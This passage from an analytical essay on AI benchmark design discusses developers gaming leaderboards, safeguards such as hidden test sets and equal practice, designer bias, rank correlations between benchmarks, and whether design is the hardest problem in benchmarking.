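Designers can also try to predict what developers will do and choose rules that make gaming unprofitable. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe this as a game in which the designer moves first. The designer announces how the test will work, and all the developers then decide at the same time how much to train their models for this benchmark alone. Each model has an underlying quality that the developers know and the designer does not. A developer's payoff is:

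payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

R is a developer's reward for its place on the leaderboard, e is its training effort for the benchmark, and c is the cost of that effort. Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

Any equilibrium provably ranks the models by quality under three assumptions: better models score higher for the same effort, each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before, and catching up is no easier for a weaker model at higher scores. The developer in last place then gains nothing from its effort and should stop. The developer above it can then stop too and still stay ahead, and so on up to the leader. So in any equilibrium, nobody trains for the benchmark.

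This can last only if it never pays to overtake the next model:

c(eᵣ) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r), for every place r from second to last

Here eᵣ is the effort that the developer in place r needs to overtake the one above it. If the condition fails for even one pair of neighbours, no equilibrium exists. Suppose first place is worth 10 units more than second, and the developer in second place can overtake the leader with 2 units of effort. It will do so, and the former leader will then train to regain its place. If the contest comes to require so much effort that one of them gives up, the other can save effort by stopping too, which makes overtaking easy again.

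Chen and colleagues present this as a description of current benchmarks, but whether it holds depends on how close the models are and how much a higher place is worth. There is some evidence that leading models are getting closer. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. The theoretical result also covers only developers that choose a definite amount of effort, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which they choose at random. It also assumes that developers know their rivals' quality more precisely than they do in practice.

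In this game, the designer's remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing. Chen and colleagues show that this changes developers' incentives as well as models' scores. After equal practice, further training helps less, so a developer needs more of it to overtake a rival. They estimated the difference by training Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, with size standing in for quality. Without equal practice, a developer could change the ranking with 18 training steps of eight examples each. After 3,000 steps of practice for every model, it would need another 384,668, according to curves fitted to the results.

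Much less practice might be enough. In one example, where a higher place is worth 1,000 training steps, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of equal practice would remove the incentive to overtake. The estimate is rough because their formula leaves out a constant factor. It also comes from a single family of models, and rival companies' models may respond to practice very differently.

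Giving each model equal practice usually requires many practice questions, but evaluators may be able to do without them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that uses one example from the benchmark and then lets each model practise on the remaining test questions. The method brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together, much as ordinary practice does.

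Designers can also steer developers' effort by how they weight different skills. Raman and colleagues' data on 12 developers fit the idea that competition directs effort. For every 10 points by which a developer's leading model trailed the best rival in a category, the developer's next leading model improved by about 4.8 more points in that category. Customers may have wanted the same improvements, so this doesn't prove that Arena caused them.

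In Chen and colleagues' game, the designer wants only a correct ranking. A designer who wanted a particular company to win could predict developers' responses just as well, and choose tasks on which that company's rivals would find it hard to catch up.

### Who is left unchecked

The table rates how well each safeguard works against five problems. "Good" means the safeguard stops most cases if the organisers apply it properly, and "some" means it makes the problem rarer or easier to detect. These ratings are rough judgements.

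| Safeguard | Training on the answers | Tuning only for the benchmark | Publishing the best of many attempts | Unequal comparisons | Biased design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and challenges | – | Some | – | Some | – |
| Fair-use policy | – | – | – | Some | – |
| Audit before publication | – | Some | – | Good | – |
| MLPerf's closed division and peer review | – | Some | – | Good | – |
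| Audit trail for the benchmark | Some | – | – | – | Some |
| Hidden test set | Good | Some | – | – | – |
| Regular replacement | Good | Some | Some | – | – |
| Limit on submissions | – | – | Good | – | – |
| Ladder | – | – | Some | – | – |
| Equal practice | – | Good | – | – | – |
| Advance commitment | – | – | – | – | Some |
| Several published designs | – | – | – | – | Some |

Most of these safeguards constrain participants. Only three do much to constrain the designer, and a determined designer could get around each of them by writing a flattering audit trail, committing early to a biased set of tasks or publishing only benchmark designs that produce the same winner. The designer also usually decides which of the other safeguards to use, and may hold the hidden test. At the TPC, competitors with a vote could reject a rule that favoured one of them, but most AI benchmarks have no such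 body.

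## Is designing the benchmark the hardest problem in benchmarking?

In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means changing a model step by step to raise its score. This is expensive, but Lambert thinks the method for doing it is much clearer than the method for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier of AI.

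Lambert compares designing a benchmark with doing well on one. Calling design the hardest problem in benchmarking is a stronger claim, because organisers also have to run the test and stop participants from gaming it. Eriksson and colleagues sort the problems of AI benchmarks into nine groups, which they describe as deeply interlinked and do not rank by importance.

### An argument with four premises

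One argument for the stronger claim goes like this:

1. Every benchmark requires choices that evidence alone does not settle.
2. Reasonable alternatives produce different winners.
3. People with a stake in the result can influence the choices.
4. Checks on participants do not detect a bias built into the design.

Therefore design is harder to get right than running or policing the test.

"Design" has to include writing the rules but not enforcing them, or the conclusion would be true by definition.

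Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They are reasons to think that design is hard, but not that it is harder than the other jobs in benchmarking. Someone could accept all four and still think it is harder to find out what a developer put in its training data.

A design choice without a single right answer is not necessarily a hard one. A supporter could point out that questions about participants do have right answers, since a model's training data either contained a test question or did not, while there may be no right answer to how much coding should count in a general ranking. But if several weights are equally reasonable, the designer can pick one and explain it. The choice becomes difficult when the ranking is supposed to produce one winner that everybody has to accept.

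### What a stated purpose can settle

A clear purpose settles many of the choices in the first premise. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise its discharge letters. It can draw the test letters at random from its own files, so that the mix of cases matches its work, and its doctors can mark the summaries. The hospital still has to make a value judgement about how many trivial mistakes are as bad as one dangerous one, but this will not change the winner if one model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The first of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is to define what a benchmark should measure.

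The format of a benchmark's questions can matter more than their subject, though designers may give it less thought. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if they shared a subject or a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another AI model, but the effect of format was twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other tests of refusal.

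A purpose such as measuring "general intelligence" settles almost nothing about a benchmark's design. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the world, but it has a limited number of rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues accept that these benchmarks can be useful, but object to presenting them as general. The first premise is therefore weak for the hospital but strong for the general rankings that attract the most attention.

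### The ImageNet replication

The second premise has strong support in some fields. On SuperGLUE, six models could come first depending on which four of its tasks were used to rank them. But the most famous benchmark of the 2010s is evidence against the premise.

ImageNet tests whether a model can recognise what is in a photograph, and by 2019 researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build that test set. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original instructions for checking them, and built a new test of 10,000 images. They also made a new version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images.

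Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a simple formula predicted the new accuracy, in per cent, from the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old test would be expected to score 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would be expected to score 57.5%, so the gap grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.1. If the better models had owed their lead to years of tuning on the old images, the gap should have shrunk. Recht and his co-authors concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. The choice of images could therefore change scores by as much as about five years of progress did, with little effect on the ranking.

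The order did change at the top. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet test fell to third, and the fourth-ranked model rose to first. The two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's design, so their experiment doesn't show how a different design would have ranked the models. Hardt describes a later experiment that tested one. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise differing from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

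### Why language models are different

Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of machine-learning benchmarks. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they drove progress for decades without a theory of why they should work.

But he does not think the stability of the ImageNet era extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. One reason is that adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, describes him as believing benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

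Hardt also points out that language models are trained on huge collections of web text, so evaluators can't know how much each model's training has prepared it for a test. In the ImageNot experiment, by contrast, every model was trained on the same images.

This weakens the argument about design. If two benchmarks disagree because some models were better prepared for one of them, the designers may not be at fault. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, giving models equal preparation brought their rankings on two mathematics tests closer together. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it, which already agreed, still agreed afterwards. Some of the evidence for the second premise therefore reflects how developers prepare their models rather than benchmark design.

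### Agreement overall, disorder at the top

Rankings on different AI benchmarks now agree fairly well. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores published by July 2026 for 12 benchmarks. Across the 96 model configurations scored on all 12, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

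These figures seem to refute the second premise, but they are compatible with complete disagreement about the best models. Both studies use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks rank ten models. They put the same five at the bottom in the same order but rank the top five in opposite orders. The differences for the top five are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add to 40. The correlation is 1 − 240/990, or 0.76, which is higher than Epoch AI's median.

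Disagreement at the top is also what one should expect, because the leading models are so similar. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its general ability and a separate strength or weakness on that benchmark. If general ability has a standard deviation of G and the specific part has one of S, the correlation between two benchmarks is:

r = G² / (G² + S²)

With G = 10 and S = 5.2, the correlation is 0.79. If the leading models differ much less in general ability, so that G is 2, but vary just as much in their specific strengths, the correlation among them is only 0.13. With normally distributed scores, the benchmarks would put 79% of all pairs of models in the same order, but only 54% of pairs of leading models, close to the 50% expected by chance.

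Benchmarks agree more when they are compared across a wide range of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that some benchmarks correlate highly even though current models rank differently on them, partly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. But when Zhu adjusted for date, that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell only from 74.5% to 59.6%, so progress over time explains only part of the agreement.

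Across the 34 models in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, coding and science scores had a correlation of 0.72. But the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another in coding, while their science scores spanned 9.1 points. Predictions of a model's science score from its coding score had a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Benchmarks also tend to give the least information about the best models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds this on all five benchmarks that it examines question by question.

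Some of the variation in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain is systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second dimension, much weaker than general ability. Models high on it were good at using computers and working as agents, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. A designer could therefore favour Anthropic by adding agent tasks, or OpenAI by adding vision and mathematics. The evidence is modest, since this dimension was only borderline significant and the ten models are from 2024 and 2025.

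A hard enough test can still have a clear winner. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, redrew its problems at random 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first of five general-purpose models in 97% of the draws. Two Qwen models that were 0.1 points apart on an older materials test were 18.7 points apart on this one. However, redrawing the problems tests only whether Astra was lucky with this selection, not whether the results would hold if the designers had included other kinds of problem or scored the answers differently.

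Adding tasks makes benchmarks built in the same way more likely to agree, but a coding benchmark and a science benchmark may disagree however large they are. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse tables, includes a proof that if two benchmarks of equal size are built independently in the same way, their expected disagreement falls exponentially as both grow. The rate depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. If the gap between those two models is half as large, the benchmarks need roughly four times as many tasks to reach the same level of agreement.

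The second premise is therefore false for most pairs of models but often true for the leading ones. Reasonable benchmarks will rarely disagree about whether a leading model from 2026 is better than one from 2023, but developers advertise and argue about whose model ranks first.

### What outsiders can find

The third premise is right that companies influence benchmarks, but readers can look at more than one. *Balance of Benchmarks* combines 5,371 published scores from 148 benchmarks, so no single designer has much control over the result. In the stricter of two tests, the whole collection also predicted rankings on other benchmarks slightly better than ten selected benchmarks did, with a correlation of 0.839 compared with 0.804.

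But a large collection creates another way to influence the ranking. When the researchers added extra copies of a benchmark and gave every entry equal weight, models moved by an average of 1.95 places out of 354. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. A company could publish several near-copies of a test that suits it, and an organiser who averaged everything equally would count them all. The scores also come from developers, so test conditions may be unequal.

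The fourth premise is true as stated. An auditor who checks only whether the vendor followed the rules will approve a correct run of a biased test. But outsiders can check the design itself for bias if they have enough data.

DecodingTrust-Fair, a benchmark of social bias, describes a person, including their race, gender, age and education, and asks the model whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. A model scores worse the more its answers differ between groups. Desai and her co-authors found that the benchmark's rankings were more closely related to rankings on tests of knowledge than to those on other tests of bias, and that the relationship with knowledge was negative. The design may put knowledgeable models at a disadvantage, because a model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences between groups and lose points for it. They found no such problem when they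 checked OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, in the same way.

The study took about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. Its data are public, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on that benchmark and compare the results with the study's at relatively low cost.

This kind of check compares a benchmark with others, so it can't reveal a bias that they all share. If every coding benchmark uses Python, for instance, their rankings may agree perfectly and still mislead someone who writes Go. Desai and colleagues also had to leave out benchmarks whose questions were not public, so the check doesn't cover hidden test sets.

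Outsiders may also find the problem too late. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, found it only after the benchmark had been in use for 18 months. The third and fourth premises show that a biased design can determine rankings for some time before anyone exposes it, but not that it will stay hidden.

### TPC-A as a mixed case

The early history of the TPC suggests that enforcing a benchmark's rules can be harder than designing it. Its members took 15 months to write and publish TPC-A, then another four years to set up challenges, audits and rules for advertising. Shanley, the TPC's historian, argues that good benchmarks, like good laws, need enforcement because even rules that look clear turn out to have loopholes. But closing a loophole means rewriting the rules, so the members spent some of those four years on design.

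The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a factor of 111, through both real improvement and skill at the benchmark.

At published prices, the first system cost $25,500 for each transaction per second, or about $840,000 in total. The record system cost $4,873 for each, or about $18 million in total. The record system therefore cost about 21 times as much and handled about five times as many transactions per second per dollar. Multiplying the two gives roughly the factor of 111.

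Most of the increase therefore came from testing a much more expensive system. The remaining factor of five came from cheaper and faster technology and better tuning, and Shanley does not estimate how much each contributed. Readers can separate the effect of the more expensive system from the rest only because TPC-A's designers required vendors to publish price with speed, a good design choice in an otherwise fairly crude benchmark. TPC-A also shows that a design can be useful without being perfect. Shanley considers it a success because it gave the industry its first objective, standard way to compare many systems.

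### Contamination, outgrown tests and validity

Contamination is only partly a design problem. Secrecy and new questions help, but even an excellent public test loses its value once its questions enter the training data, and outsiders can't inspect the leading companies' training data. Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a worse student who has crammed for an exam and a better one who has not. Giving every model the same practice makes the comparison fairer, and evaluators don't need to find out which models had crammed. Contamination is hard to detect, but organisers know what to do about it if they have the money and access to the models.

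Models can outgrow a benchmark when its questions become too easy, which is a design problem. Zhu cites a study of 60 benchmarks that found nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. New questions can solve this for a while. In *FrontierMat*, for example, 39% of the problems were not solved by any general-purpose model.

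The problem is worse if models become better than the people who mark their answers. Hardt explains that researchers hope to use AI models as judges, but these tend to favour themselves. Statistical methods can correct a judge by comparing some of its marks with those of human experts. But if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of expert marks would. For example, 200 expert marks and an AI judge would give a result no more precise than 400 expert marks alone.

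If nobody has the expertise a benchmark needs, designing it better won't help. Designers can avoid this problem by using only tasks that a program can check, such as writing code or formal proofs, but this leaves out much of what people want from AI.

Validity, or whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim, is almost entirely a design problem. Bias is one way a benchmark can be invalid, but a benchmark that is fair to every system can still measure the wrong thing.

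Zhu's study shows how hard it is to settle what a benchmark measures, even for someone with a full table of scores and no stake in the result. Four of the study's 12 benchmarks, the economic ones, are meant to represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu tested whether these four measure anything distinct from general ability, using criteria fixed before the analysis. After an adjustment for release date, the four did not form a group of their own, which suggests that they measure nothing distinct. Zhu then predicted each model's score on one economic benchmark from its scores on the other 11. Describing a model by three abilities gave slightly better predictions than describing it by one, which suggests that a single general score misses something. But the three abilities also gave better predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so whatever the general score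 misses is not specific to economic work. With another family of statistical methods, one ability predicted the economic scores better than three.

Ensuring validity is arguably the hardest problem in benchmarking, at least for benchmarks of general ability. This is mostly the designer's job, so the claim that design is the hardest problem is close to right, but its four premises rely too much on influence and hidden bias. Competitors have a reason to check whether a benchmark favours a rival, but much less reason to check whether it misjudges them all equally.
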